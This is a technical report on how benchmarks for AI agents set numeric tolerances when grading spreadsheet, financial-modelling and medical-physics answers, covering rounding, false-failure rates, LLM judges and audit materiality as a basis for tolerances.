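The result for revenue depends on the precision that the question asks for:

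| Revenue required to the nearest | Expected | With the invoice missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 48,213,467 | 48,209,000 | Fails |
| $1,000 | 48.213 million | 48.209 million | Fails |
| $10,000 | 48.21 million | 48.21 million | Passes |
| $100,000 | 48.2 million | 48.2 million | Passes |

When answers are rounded to the nearest $100,000, much larger mistakes also pass. The one-unit condition accepts 48.1 million, which could be rounded from revenue as low as $48,050,000, about $163,000 too low.

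To be sure of catching an error, a question must ask for an answer rounded to a unit smaller than half the error. For the missing invoice, the unit must be below about $2,234. The benchmark's house standards, a set of modelling conventions that every agent receives, call for millions of dollars to two decimals, which is a unit of $10,000. That format suits a summary page, but a question that asked for revenue in it would not catch the missing invoice.

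Coarse precision can also hide faulty logic. Poeltl and colleagues warn against dividing a yearly cost evenly between months when the cost arises daily. At $100,000 a day, January should cost $3.1 million, but the shortcut gives about $3.04 million. If the question asks for the nearest $0.1 million, an agent using the shortcut reports $3.0 million, which is one unit away and passes. For February, the correct answer is $2.8 million, so the agent's $3.0 million is two units away and fails.

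A stated precision specifies how to write an answer, but it doesn't allow for sound methods that give different results. Workman and colleagues set some of SpatialBench's tolerances to allow for these differences. In one example, an answer can differ by up to 50 from the expected count of 1,374,915 biological cells, because reasonable analysts may filter the data in a different order. A tolerance of one part in a million would allow a difference of only 1. MBABench-2.0 can be this strict only if its instructions lead to a single answer. Its designers revised the instructions repeatedly to remove ambiguities and included no open-ended questions.

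### When one answer fails the whole workbook

DayMonthYear, one of the harder tasks, has 130 questions. If the grader wrongly rejected 0.1% of correct answers, and these errors were independent, a perfect workbook would fail about 12% of the time. At 1%, it would fail 73% of the time. This is a good reason to allow one unit of rounding, even though some wrong answers will pass.

A false pass on one question matters less because a modelling error usually affects several answers. MBABench-2.0 samples its questions at random from each model's main results and time periods, so another question may reveal the error.

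Most of the errors that Poeltl and colleagues found were too large for the tolerance to matter. On DayMonthYear, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for a movement of 26.4 million. Among attempts that failed the accuracy criterion, the two main causes were misread instructions (44%) and a lack of professional judgment (28%). None of the five causes listed was rounding. However, this analysis covers only failed attempts, so it can't show how many wrong answers the rule accepted.

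### Scoring rounding separately

MBABench-2.0 checks whether an answer has the right value under accuracy, and uses a separate Rounding category to check whether the agent rounded it as instructed. If a question asks for an answer to the nearest cent and the agent leaves 41.8862, the answer is accurate but badly presented.

The Rounding category has three criteria. Intermediate calculations must keep full precision, final outputs must have a sensible number of digits, and the workbook must state its rounding convention near the figures. When all the benchmark's criteria apply, the accuracy criterion is worth 10.36% of the score and the whole Rounding category is worth 1%. The weighting formula splits that 1% into about 0.56% for full precision and 0.22% for each of the other two.

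The separation makes the accuracy result easier to interpret. An agent that leaves two extra digits has still built the right model, and failing all 130 answers for that would hide what it can do. A separate check can also catch rounding that doesn't show in the answers. If an agent rounds the sample workbook's growth rate to 0.054 before using it, next year's revenue is about $14,000 too high but still $50.8 million to the nearest $0.1 million. The answer passes, but a grader that reads the formulas can find the early rounding. GPT-5.6 Sol made this kind of mistake on some tasks when it ran inside Excel.

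The main objection is that rounding is sometimes part of the correct value, as with invoices billed in whole cents. If the task is to calculate the amount due, an unrounded $41.8862 is wrong, yet the agent loses only a fraction of a percent of its score.

The low weight also means an agent can ignore the rounding instructions and still pass the benchmark. A workbook passes if all its answers are correct and it breaks only a few other criteria, including up to two "highly important" and three "important" ones. Of the three Rounding criteria, one is "highly important" and two are "important".

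The separation between rounding and accuracy is also incomplete. Rounding too little affects only the Rounding category, but rounding too much can make the answer itself wrong. If the question asks for precision to 0.1% and the correct answer is 5.4%, an agent that reports 5% is off by four units of 0.1% and fails on accuracy. This seems fair, since a reader can round 5.37% to 5.4% but can't recover 5.4% from 5%.

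Separate scores are better for a financial modelling benchmark, as long as the accuracy check treats rounding as part of the value where a contract or payment requires it.

The rounding convention can be hard to state correctly. Several agents labelled figures "rounded to $0.01" when the cells displayed two decimals but the formulas kept full precision. In one workbook that Claude Fable 5.1 built in Excel, none of the 12,483 formulas under such a label rounded anything. Poeltl and colleagues count this as a fault, but the agents may have copied the wording suggested in the house standards, which is almost the same ("$mm, rounded to $0.01mm"). Claude Opus 5 avoided the problem by writing that figures were "shown to" a given precision.

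### The first MBABench

In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each submitted workbook with the reference workbook and judged whether the final calculations were right. The paper describes no numeric tolerance and has no Rounding category, though it has a formatting criterion for number notation. Finance experts checked 24 attempts and disagreed with the model's judgment of the final calculations in three of them.

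A fixed rule makes these verdicts repeatable, but a language model can also check how the agent reached a number. In one attempt, an agent calculating a company's earnings over the last twelve months added up the wrong range of quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still matched the expected value. The language model detected the faulty range and failed the workbook. Any numeric rule, including MBABench-2.0's, would accept that answer, so another question or one of the criteria for formulas would have to catch the mistake.

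## SpreadsheetBench 2: when every cell must match

In MBABench-2.0, one wrong answer fails the accuracy criterion even on a task with 130 questions. SpreadsheetBench 2 applies the same principle to far more cells. Its 321 tasks require an agent to change an average of 593.5 cells each and to leave the rest of the workbook unchanged.

The grader finds the cells that need changing by comparing the starting workbook with the reference workbook. These are the target cells, and all the others are preserved cells. The best model in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved the following cell scores (the average share of target cells that match) and task scores (the share of tasks in which every cell matches, preserved cells included):

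| Category | Tasks | Average target cells | Cell score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template completion | 97 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |

The other 24 tasks ask for charts, and a model that can read images grades them against a checklist. With these tasks included, the overall task score is 34.89%.

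Later scores are mixed. 张 (2026), in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*, reported in September that the spreadsheet agent in WPS, a Chinese office suite, ranked first with 50.86%. But when *RubricCraft* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on 259 of the tasks without charts, only 190 of their 777 workbooks passed, or 24.5%. In an earlier study, the older Opus 4.6 had passed 97 of 297 such tasks, or 32.7%. The two studies used different agent software and different selections of tasks, which probably explains more of the drop than any decline in the models.

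### What counts as a match

On the benchmark's website, Ma and colleagues write that the final answer "must exactly match" the reference. For numbers this isn't literally true. According to *RubricCraft*, the benchmark's comparison program has a tolerance of 1%. The study of agent skills pairs the same 1% with its allowance of 0.01 at zero, which gives these results for the sample workbook:

| Cell | Difference allowed | Harmless variant | Wrong variant |
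|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 482,134.67 | Passes | Passes |
| Growth rate | 0.000537 | Passes | Fails |
| Value per share | 0.419 | Passes | Passes |
| Balance check | 0.01 | Passes | Fails |

There are no false failures, but a workbook with both the missing invoice and the wrong value per share would pass if its other two cells were right.

In a larger workbook, the missing invoice can still make a smaller figure that depends on revenue fail the check. With a 1% tolerance, a cell fails if leaving out the invoice changes it by the invoice's full amount and its correct value is less than $446,738. A wide tolerance is therefore less risky when the grader checks hundreds of connected cells than when it checks one.

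### How small error rates add up

Requiring every cell to match also gives the grader more chances to fail a correct workbook. Let p be the probability that it wrongly fails any one correct cell. That cell passes with probability 1 − p. If the workbook has n cells and the grader's mistakes are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of a false failure for the whole workbook is:

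1 − (1 − p)^n

For 594 cells, a false-failure rate of one in a thousand fails about 45% of correct workbooks. One in ten thousand still fails about 6%. The categories differ widely because their workbooks differ in size:

| Target cells | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 66 (template completion) | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| 657 (debugging) | 48% | 6.4% |
| 1,165 (financial modelling) | 69% | 11% |

When n × p is small, the result is close to n × p, so doubling the number of cells roughly doubles the risk. To wrongly fail fewer than 1% of correct workbooks with 594 cells, the grader can wrongly fail at most about one correct cell in 59,000.

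A few very large workbooks raise the average size, so a failure rate based on that average is too high for a typical task. Half the tasks that *RubricCraft* studied have 142 target cells or fewer. If the grader wrongly fails one correct cell in a thousand, it fails 13% of correct workbooks with 142 target cells.

### When one choice moves many cells

The formula assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent, which is a poor assumption for a spreadsheet because the cells feed into one another. In the forecast that uses the rounded growth rate of 0.054, next year's revenue is $14,464.04 too high, an error of 0.03%, so it passes at a 1% tolerance. But if next year's profit should be $1 million and the costs don't depend on revenue, profit is too high by the same dollar amount, which is an error of 1.4%. The profit cell fails, and so do tax and net income if they are fixed percentages of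 profit. In a model with monthly columns, this one rounding choice could cause dozens of failures.

The probability that a workbook fails depends heavily on whether cell failures cluster. If each of n cells has the same false-failure rate p, that probability ranges from p, when all the cells fail together, to n × p, when no two cells ever fail together. For 594 cells and a rate of 0.001, the range is 0.1% to 59%. Independent failures give the 45% above. If the cells instead fail in blocks of about 50, there are only about 12 independent chances to fail, and the probability drops to 1.2%.

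A benchmark designer therefore can't simply put a false-failure rate measured cell by cell into the formula. If 5% of correct workbooks round an input early, and this pushes 200 of the 594 cells in each outside the tolerance, an audit of individual cells would find a false-failure rate of 1.7%. The formula would then predict that practically every correct workbook fails, when only 5% do. The designer has to count the correct workbooks that fail as well as the cells that fail.

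An isolated false failure lowers the cell score of a 594-cell workbook by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas the early rounding lowers it by 34. Either one makes the whole task fail, because every cell must match.

Real errors can also make many cells fail together. In one financial modelling task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells in a model of a bank. *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports that it wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding for book value per share, but the cell references didn't fit the workbook's row layout. Only 4.1% of the target cells matched. A reviewer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell this from a correct workbook in which one rounding choice near the top differed from the reference. The reviewer has to trace the failed cells back to the first one that differs and decide whether that difference is a mistake.

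### Most of the gap is probably real error

A single cell that the agent got wrong fails the whole task, just as a correct cell marked wrong does. The gap between 89.69% of cells and 34.00% of tasks in financial modelling therefore doesn't measure how often correct cells are marked wrong.

Every task that passed has a cell score of 100%, so the 66 financial modelling tasks that failed must have averaged about 84.4% for the overall score to be 89.69%. That means about 16% of their target cells didn't match. The failed debugging tasks averaged only 43.6%. At a tolerance of 1%, stray rounding differences are unlikely to cause that many mismatches, although an early rounding choice could account for some of them. *SpreadsheetBench 2* used an AI agent to classify Opus 4.6's failures and found that the main causes were that the model hadn't inspected the workbook well enough or had picked the wrong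 cells to change.

The newer models' results in *RubricCraft* give a more detailed picture. Of the 587 workbooks that failed:

| Share of target cells that matched | Failed workbooks | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 312 | 53% |
| 80% to 95% | 134 | 23% |
| 95% or more | 141 | 24% |

A false failure that affects only one or two cells will nearly always be in the last group. Isolated false failures can therefore explain at most about a quarter of these results, and presumably much less, because a workbook with 97% of its cells right can still contain a serious mistake. Clustered false failures could be in any of the three groups.

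However, even a few false failures could change the ranking, because the top three models solved 34, 33 and 31 of the 100 financial modelling tasks. The two scores can also rank models differently. On template tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro got more cells right than GPT-5.2 (86.06% against 83.84%) but completed fewer tasks (28.87% against 35.05%), because more of its workbooks had at least one mismatch.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges that exact matching may undercount solutions that are equivalent to the reference but written differently. To limit this, the benchmark requires every task to have a single correct solution. For each task, two finance professionals who hadn't written it tried to solve it without seeing the reference workbook, then reviewed it. These reviews led to repairs on 96 of the 321 tasks.

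Some wrong expected values seem to have survived. AI reviewers in the *RubricCraft* study examined 19 tasks and judged the reference workbook wrong on 11. Those tasks weren't a random sample. The researchers' software had changed their grading criteria after comparing attempts by three different models, so they were more likely to include disputed references. Still, if one reference cell is wrong by more than the tolerance, every correct workbook fails, even when the other 593 cells match.

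### Allowing a number of mismatches

*RubricCraft* graded the workbooks by running the benchmark's comparison program inside its own short wrapper program, which turns the cell results into a pass or a fail. A workbook passes if every target cell matches and at least 99.8% of the preserved cells are unchanged. The original task score requires every preserved cell to match as well.

The 0.2% allowance limits how many cells can be wrong, but not the size of each error. The median task in the study has 6,374 preserved cells, so up to 12 of them can be wrong by any amount. A 1% tolerance on the size of errors would instead allow all 6,374 cells to be wrong by up to 1% each.

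A count allowance is very effective against isolated false failures. If the grader wrongly fails one preserved cell in a thousand, independently, a correct workbook of this size has about six mismatches on average. Without the allowance it fails 99.8% of the time, and with it only about 1.4%. (The true rate per cell should be lower, because many preserved cells contain typed numbers that recalculation can't change.)

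The allowance gives little protection against clusters of mismatched cells. If an equivalent way of calculating an input moves 50 preserved cells to just outside the tolerance, the workbook fails. But if an agent accidentally replaces a preserved $80 million valuation with zero, the workbook may pass, because formulas often don't depend on a final result and only that one cell changes. The allowance is thus most likely to let errors through at the end of a calculation, where the figures people read tend to be. A grader could reduce this risk by setting a second, wider tolerance for the forgiven cells, or by never forgiving a cell that contains a main result.

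The allowance also disappears in workbooks with fewer than 500 preserved cells, where 0.2% is less than one cell and so every cell has to match. If the same percentage applied to target cells, it would allow two mismatches in an average financial modelling task, one in a task with 594 target cells and none in an average template task.

One workbook in the study failed in a way that neither kind of allowance could sensibly fix. The task was to repair a model of a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money), and the instructions included replacing typed numbers with formulas. All 21 target cells matched, but only 4,390 of the 4,436 preserved cells did, leaving 46 mismatches where the rule allowed eight. The first mismatch was an interest rate. The reference workbook had 0.053 typed into the cell, while the agent had linked it to another cell that adds 0.018 and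 0.035. The values are equal, but on this task the program compares formulas instead of values, so no numeric tolerance would have made a difference. Only nine of the 259 tasks compare formulas. Another eight compare font colours, and the remaining 242 compare values.

*RubricCraft* instead proposes having a language model grade each workbook against written criteria. This judge failed 2.4% of the workbooks with at least 95% of their target cells right, compared with 42.6% for the cell-by-cell rule. However, it passed 29.5% of those with fewer than 80% right, none of which the cell-by-cell rule can pass. The judge also needed calculated numbers. One agent's bond model gave a gain of $15,825 where the reference had $825. The judge gave this bond model full marks before the file was recalculated and 2.7 out of 4 afterward.

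## MedPhysBench: deriving a tolerance from rounded inputs

SpreadsheetBench 2 allows the same 1% difference whether a cell contains a sum of invoices or a company valuation. In *MedPhysBench*, Omar Nusrat measured how far rounding could move each type of answer and set each tolerance accordingly. The benchmark has ten programs that generate problems in medical physics, such as calibrating a radiation beam or calculating how thick a treatment room's wall must be. The professional guidelines for these calculations don't include a limit on how far a hand calculation can differ from an exact answer, so Nusrat had to derive the limits.

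### From input changes to a tolerance

Each program generates problems at three levels of difficulty. For each level, the procedure is:

1. Generate 300 problems.
2. In each problem, change every decimal input at random by up to 0.05% and recalculate the answer. Repeat this 20 times and record the largest change in the answer.
3. Take the 99th percentile of the 300 recorded changes, which only about three problems exceed.
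4. Add the largest change that rounding the final answer can cause.
5. Choose the narrowest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the sum.

Rounding to four significant digits can change a number by at most 0.05%, the figure used in step 2. Rounding to three digits can change it by up to 0.5%. The table gives the results in percent for five of the ten programs, using the level with the largest input effect.

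| Calculation | Effect of input changes | Final rounding | Sum | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a treatment beam | 0.252 | 0.05 | 0.302 | 0.5 |
| Machine setting for a treatment | 0.310 | 0.50 | 0.810 | 1 |
| Wall of a treatment room | 0.081 | 0.50 | 0.581 | 1 |
| Radioactive decay | 0.817 | 0.50 | 1.317 | 2 |
| Dose from a source inside the body | 0.168 | 0.50 | 0.668 | 2 (widened from 1) |

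The other five programs have a tolerance of 1%.

In eight of the ten programs, rounding the final answer contributes more to the tolerance than rounding the inputs does. Beam calibration has the narrowest tolerance because it is the only program that requires four significant digits. If the other nine also required four, each of their derived tolerances would drop by at least one step on the list. Requiring one more digit is often the easiest way to make a grader stricter without rejecting correct answers.

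The list of permitted tolerances also makes grading looser. The measurement supports a tolerance of 0.581% for the wall calculation, but the tolerance applied is 1%, which is 72% larger.

Radioactive decay has the largest input effect because some problems ask how long a source takes to decay from one activity to another. The time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two activities, and that logarithm is close to zero when the ratio is close to one. Changing both activities by 0.05% in opposite directions changes the time by about 0.14% if the activity falls from 200 to 100, but by about 1% if it falls from 110 to 100.

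### Rounding in the middle of a calculation

The procedure changes only the inputs, so it assumes that the solver keeps enough digits in intermediate steps. Nusrat checked this assumption for one program, which calculates the dose from a radioactive source placed inside the body, and widened that program's tolerance by hand as a result.

In the hardest of these problems, the solver has to calculate the distance from the source to a point in the body. Rounding a distance near 0.5 cm to the nearest 0.01 cm can change it by 1%. The dose falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a 1% error in the distance causes an error of about 2% in the dose. The source stops at three positions, which reduces the effect on the total dose. In 10,000 generated problems, rounding every distance changed the total dose by at most 1.0%. Adding the 0.668% from the table gives about 1.7%, so Nusrat raised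 the tolerance from 1% to 2%.

In a spreadsheet, this matters mainly when an agent calculates something outside the workbook and types in a rounded result.

The procedure also leaves whole numbers, tables and lists unchanged. The hardest X-ray filter problems take their inputs from a list of readings, so the procedure measures no effect from rounding those inputs. A spreadsheet version would have to change the numbers inside ranges too, since most of a workbook's inputs are in columns.

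Nusrat's programs round each input to the digits printed in the problem before calculating the expected answer, so the solver and the grader start from the same numbers. A spreadsheet benchmark should do the same. If the task gives a rate as 8.5% but the reference workbook uses 8.47%, the right fix is to change the workbook to 8.5%.

### Testing the tolerances against 97 known mistakes

A tolerance that accepts legitimate rounding may also accept mistakes, so Nusrat listed 97 mistakes a physicist could make and wrote a function to calculate the wrong answer for each. Nusrat drew the list from the professional guidelines, finished it before testing any models, and added nothing later, so the results could not influence the choice of mistakes.

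Many of the mistakes are possible at more than one level of difficulty, giving 180 combinations. For each, Nusrat calculated 500 wrong answers and counted how many the grader rejected. It rejected every one in 107 combinations. The results depended on the typical (median) size of the error:

- In 146 combinations, the typical error was at least twice the tolerance. The grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers, and at least 95% in all but 12 of these combinations.
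- In 26 combinations, the typical error was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected at most 48%.

Most of the mistakes that stay hidden are omitted corrections or slightly wrong table lookups:

| Calculation | Mistake | Wrong answers rejected, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Beam calibration | Leaving out the correction for the polarity of the detector's voltage | 0% |
| Beam calibration | Leaving out the correction for the electrometer, which measures the detector's charge | 0% |
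| Beam calibration | Using the equation for a different position of a lead foil | 0% |
| Beam calibration | Skipping the lead-foil conversion | 1% |
| Beam calibration | Taking the nearest table row instead of interpolating | 2% |
| Machine setting | Swapping the field sizes used to look up two scatter factors | 1% |
| Dose from a source inside the body | Leaving out the factor for how dose changes with distance in tissue | 2% |

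In one of the benchmark's published calibration problems, leaving out the polarity correction changes the answer by about 0.22%, and leaving out the electrometer correction changes it by 0.16%, both well within the 0.5% tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2% would catch the first error, but it would also reject correct answers, because rounding alone can change an answer by 0.3%. Leaving out both corrections is even harder to detect, because the errors have opposite signs and combine to only about 0.06%. Nusrat found a case in GPT-6 Luna's calibration answers where two errors offset each other and the result passed.

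The test measures which mistakes the grader can detect, not how often models make them. Some are common, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a distance correction in 19 of 20 machine-setting problems, which made its answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. The 1% tolerance catches all errors of that size, but a 5% tolerance would have let some pass.

### Other ways to test a grader

Nusrat also shifted correct answers by 0.9 and 1.1 times the tolerance. The grader accepted all 9,000 answers shifted by 0.9 times the tolerance and rejected all 9,000 shifted by 1.1 times. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a study of automatically generated science tasks for AI agents, reports a similar test with narrower margins. Its graders accepted every change up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every change from 1.01 times upward.

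These tests can find a bug in the comparison program, but any tolerance would pass them, even 50%. A more useful test in the same study checked answers that ignored one of the inputs, and the graders rejected all 9,901. Like Nusrat's list, this tests the tolerance against a mistake that could actually happen.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that work across several office applications, planted wrong values in the middle of workflows. Automatic checks of later steps caught 4,711 of them, checks of the final result caught 823, and another 6,394 showed up as differences in what the workflow wrote or produced. The remaining 5,929 went unnoticed.

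Writing 97 mistakes by hand takes expertise, but a program can produce simpler ones. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes a system for grading programming homework. The system makes small changes to the correct solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", then works out how many test inputs the grader needs to expose every faulty version. One exercise needed 21 inputs to expose nine faulty versions. A spreadsheet benchmark could do the same with the formulas in its reference workbook, for example by ending a SUM one row early or pointing a formula at the neighbouring column. The designer would then recalculate each faulty copy to see which mistakes still pass.

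### A terminal value

Nusrat's method suits company valuations because they often depend heavily on a few rounded rates. A valuation usually forecasts cash flow for several years and then adds a terminal value, which is an estimate of what all later cash flows are worth:

terminal value = C / (r − g)

C is the first year's cash flow after the forecast ends, r is the discount rate and g is the annual growth rate after that. Suppose C is $4 million, r is 8.47% and g is 2.5%. The terminal value is $4 million / 0.0597, or about $67.0 million. If an agent types the discount rate as 8.5%, the terminal value becomes $4 million / 0.06, or about $66.7 million. A change of only 0.03 percentage points in the rate lowers the terminal value by 0.5%, or $335,000.

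Entering the rate as 8.5% changes it by 0.35% of its value, seven times the 0.05% that Nusrat allowed. If the designer reused that 0.05% for all three inputs, the terminal value would move by at most 0.14%. The designer has to change the inputs by an amount that matches the rounding the task permits.

If the agent may round the rate to a tenth of a percentage point, the rate can move by up to 0.05 points. That changes the terminal value by up to 0.84%. Giving the answer in millions with one decimal adds about 0.07%, so the narrowest suitable tolerance on Nusrat's list is 1%. The method's second half then tests that tolerance against known mistakes:

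| Change to the calculation | Effect on terminal value | Verdict at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate typed as 8.5% | −0.50% | Passes |
| Invoice of $4,467.38 missing from the cash flow | −0.11% | Passes |
| Growth of 2.4% instead of 2.5% | −1.65% | Fails |
| Cash flow from one year too early | −2.44% | Fails |
| Growth left out | −29.5% | Fails |

The missing invoice goes undetected for the same reason as the polarity correction. Omitting the invoice changes the cell by less than a quarter as much as the permitted rounding does, so no tolerance on this cell can accept the rounded rate and reject the omission.

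### Why the tolerance differs from cell to cell

When the discount rate rises by d, the terminal value falls by this fraction:

d / (r − g + d)

The smaller the gap between the two rates, the larger the effect of the same rounding. With growth still at 2.5%:

| Discount rate | Typed as | Fall in terminal value | Largest change from rounding to 0.1 points | Tolerance from Nusrat's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
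| 12.47% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 0.50% | 1% |
| 8.47% | 8.5% | 0.5% | 0.84% | 1% |
| 5.47% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 3.97% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 3.47% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.4% | None is wide enough |

Valuations often include a grid that repeats this formula for several discount and growth rates. A single tolerance would be too strict in the corner where the rates are close and too loose in the opposite corner. When growth is 2.5%, using the cash flow from one year too early lowers the terminal value by 2.44% at any discount rate. This error exceeds the derived tolerance at a discount rate of 8.47% but falls within it at 3.97%.

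Later cells can be even more sensitive. Suppose the sample workbook's value per share of $41.8862 comes entirely from a terminal value five years away, and the company's debt equals a third of its total value. Typing 8.5% lowers the terminal value by 0.50% and increases the discount over the five years, so the company's value falls by 0.64%. Because the debt stays the same, the value per share falls by 0.96%, to $41.49, which is further from the expected value than the wrong variant, $41.50.

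A grader can avoid this if it can identify the rounded input. It puts the agent's 8.5% into a copy of the reference workbook, recalculates the copy and compares the agent's later cells with the results. The expected terminal value becomes $66,666,667, and the tolerance only has to cover binary arithmetic error and the rounding of the answer. The missing invoice then shows up as a difference of about $74,000. The grader can check the input cell separately to decide whether 8.5% was acceptable.

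If the inputs are hard to match up, the grader can recalculate the reference workbook many times with slightly different inputs and record the range of values in each cell. This gives every cell its own limits in its own unit, but it can't detect a mistake smaller than the permitted rounding.

### The sample workbook

The sample workbook shows what happens if a designer copies Nusrat's 0.05% input changes and list of tolerances. Assume revenue is the sum of 10,000 invoices, the growth rate compares two years' revenue, and the value per share comes from the valuation with debt.

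| Cell | Tolerance | Difference allowed | Harmless variant | Wrong variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.2% | 96,426.93 | Passes | Passes |
| Growth rate | 5% | 0.0027 | Passes | Passes |
| Value per share | 0.5% | 0.21 | Passes | Fails |
| Balance check | Any | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Revenue gets the narrowest tolerance on the list, which is still more than 20 times the missing invoice. The growth rate gets the widest because changing each year's revenue by 0.05% can move it by almost 2% of its value, and rounding it to 5.4% can add another 0.9%. The balance check fails, as it does under any purely relative tolerance.

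These errors come from the settings, and the method can avoid them. Invoices are exact to the cent, so the designer shouldn't change them. If the inputs to the value per share are exact too, only the rounding of the final answers remains. Each tolerance is then half the smallest unit needed, which gives the right verdict on all eight variants. The method widens the tolerance only where a task permits rounding earlier in the calculation.

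### When experts set the limits

To allow for differences between sound methods, Workman and colleagues varied the method instead of the inputs. They calculated each answer in several valid ways, measured the spread of the results and set the tolerance wide enough to accept them all.

For example, Workman and colleagues allow a difference of 50 cells in a count of 1,374,915, so an analyst passes whether they discard cells with fewer than 10 detected molecules or cells with 10 or fewer. An analyst who wrongly discards 40% of the cells fails by a huge margin. The tolerance is well justified because it is based on both a difference that should pass and a mistake that should fail. However, the two are far apart in size, and Workman and colleagues don't report how often smaller mistakes pass.

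Their tolerance of 0.05 on standardised scores is less convincing. The task asks the agent to scale each cell's measurements to a total of 250, take logarithms, and standardise each gene by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. The agent then reports the average score for one gene, which is always zero because standardising subtracts the gene's average. An agent that skips the scaling and the logarithms also gets zero, as does one that guesses it. Narrowing the tolerance wouldn't help. A test against known mistakes would have revealed the problem. The solution is to ask for a different number, such as the score of one cell.

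*scBench* generally sets wider tolerances for tasks that name only a goal, such as removing low-quality cells, than for tasks that name a method, because they leave more freedom. When a published study doesn't report a setting that affects the answer, the benchmark uses a standard value and widens the tolerance. One task expects 12 groups of cells and accepts 10 to 14.

That approach would work badly for valuations, where equally acceptable conventions can give different answers. Some analysts assume that cash arrives at the end of each year, others that it arrives halfway through. At a discount rate of 8.47%, this choice changes the present value of a cash flow by about 4%. A tolerance wide enough for both conventions would also accept a terminal value based on the wrong year's cash flow, so the task should state which convention to use.

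Nusrat's benchmark had the same difficulty. A second version of the solution code, written from the problem statements, exposed five problems that allowed more than one defensible method, and Nusrat rewrote them. One ambiguity remained in the wall problems, which left out a factor describing how often the beam points in a given direction. For some of these problems, using the factor's value from the official guideline's examples makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner than the expected answer, a difference that careful measurement of rounding effects couldn't have prevented.

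scBench's asymmetric limits set one allowance below the expected value, a, and another above it, b:

e − a ≤ x ≤ e + b

A spreadsheet grader could use this to accept truncated figures. Truncating a positive amount to whole cents lowers it by up to a cent, so setting a to 0.01 and b to 0.005 would accept both 41.88 and 41.89 for the sample workbook's value per share.

A one-sided limit is riskier. In one scBench task, the expected answer is that a gene's activity falls to about 42% of its original level, but any answer of about 47% or less passes, even 3%. This makes sense if the question is whether the activity fell substantially, but a cell in a financial model normally needs a limit on both sides.

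Terminal values need different upper and lower limits when the discount rate is close to the growth rate. With growth of 2.5% and a discount rate of 2.97%, raising the discount rate by 0.05 points lowers the terminal value by 9.6%, while lowering it by 0.05 points raises the value by 11.9%. A symmetric tolerance of 9.6% would reject some values calculated from correctly rounded inputs, and one of 11.9% would accept low values that rounding can't explain. Recalculating the workbook with the raised and lowered discount rates gives the two limits.

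## Audit materiality as a basis for cell tolerances

The tolerances in MedPhysBench depend on how far rounding can move an answer. Auditors instead work out how large an error in a company's accounts would have to be to change a reader's decision, and they call this size materiality. Two benchmarks of financial reasoning cite audit practice as a reason to accept answers up to 5% off, and one of them allows errors of up to 15% in intermediate steps.

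### How auditors set the amount

The international rules are in IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The UK version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), comes from the Financial Reporting Council and follows it closely. Under both, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts, either alone or combined with other misstatements. Auditors turn this into a number as follows:

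1. They choose a base figure that readers care about, such as pre-tax profit, revenue or net assets.
2. They take a percentage of it, which gives materiality for the accounts as a whole.
3. They set a lower working threshold, called performance materiality.
4. They revise these amounts if they learn something during the audit that would have led them to choose differently.

Both standards illustrate the second step with the same examples. An auditor might use 5% of pre-tax profit for a profit-making manufacturer, or 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation. Neither text gives any other percentages, and both say that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate.

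Suppose the company in the sample workbook keeps 20% of its revenue as pre-tax profit. Its profit is then $9,642,693.48, and 5% of that is $482,134.67. (Taking 1% of revenue gives the same amount, because 5% of 20% is 1%.)

Auditors have a lot of freedom in setting materiality, so two careful auditors could easily arrive at different amounts for the same company. If an unusual event has wiped out this year's profit, they may use a normal level based on past years. If an owner takes most of the profit as salary, they may use profit before that salary. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities* advises choosing lower percentages when the risk of error is high, and describes auditors who average three or four base figures.

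Performance materiality accounts for small errors that add up. Two errors of $300,000 are each below materiality of $482,134.67, but together they exceed it, and the auditor may have missed others. The FRC calls this aggregation risk. Neither standard gives a percentage for performance materiality, and both describe setting it as a matter of judgment. The examples below assume 75% of materiality, or $361,601.01.

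Similarly, *AS 2105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors of US public companies to express materiality as a specified amount, then set a lower "tolerable misstatement" for individual accounts. It does not specify any percentage.

### What happens to errors below the threshold

Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), auditors list every misstatement they find, even an immaterial one, unless it is "clearly trivial", and they ask management to correct everything on the list.

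"Clearly trivial" errors are of a much smaller order of magnitude than material ones and don't matter individually or together, whether judged by size, nature or circumstances. The term is therefore narrower than "not material". If there is any doubt about whether an error is clearly trivial, it goes on the list. PCAOB's *AS 2810* has almost the same rule.

| Size of error | What the auditor does |
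|---|---|
| Clearly trivial | Can leave it off the list |
| Larger, but not material | Lists it and asks for a correction, but can still approve the accounts without one |
| Material | Can't give the accounts a clean opinion unless the company corrects it |

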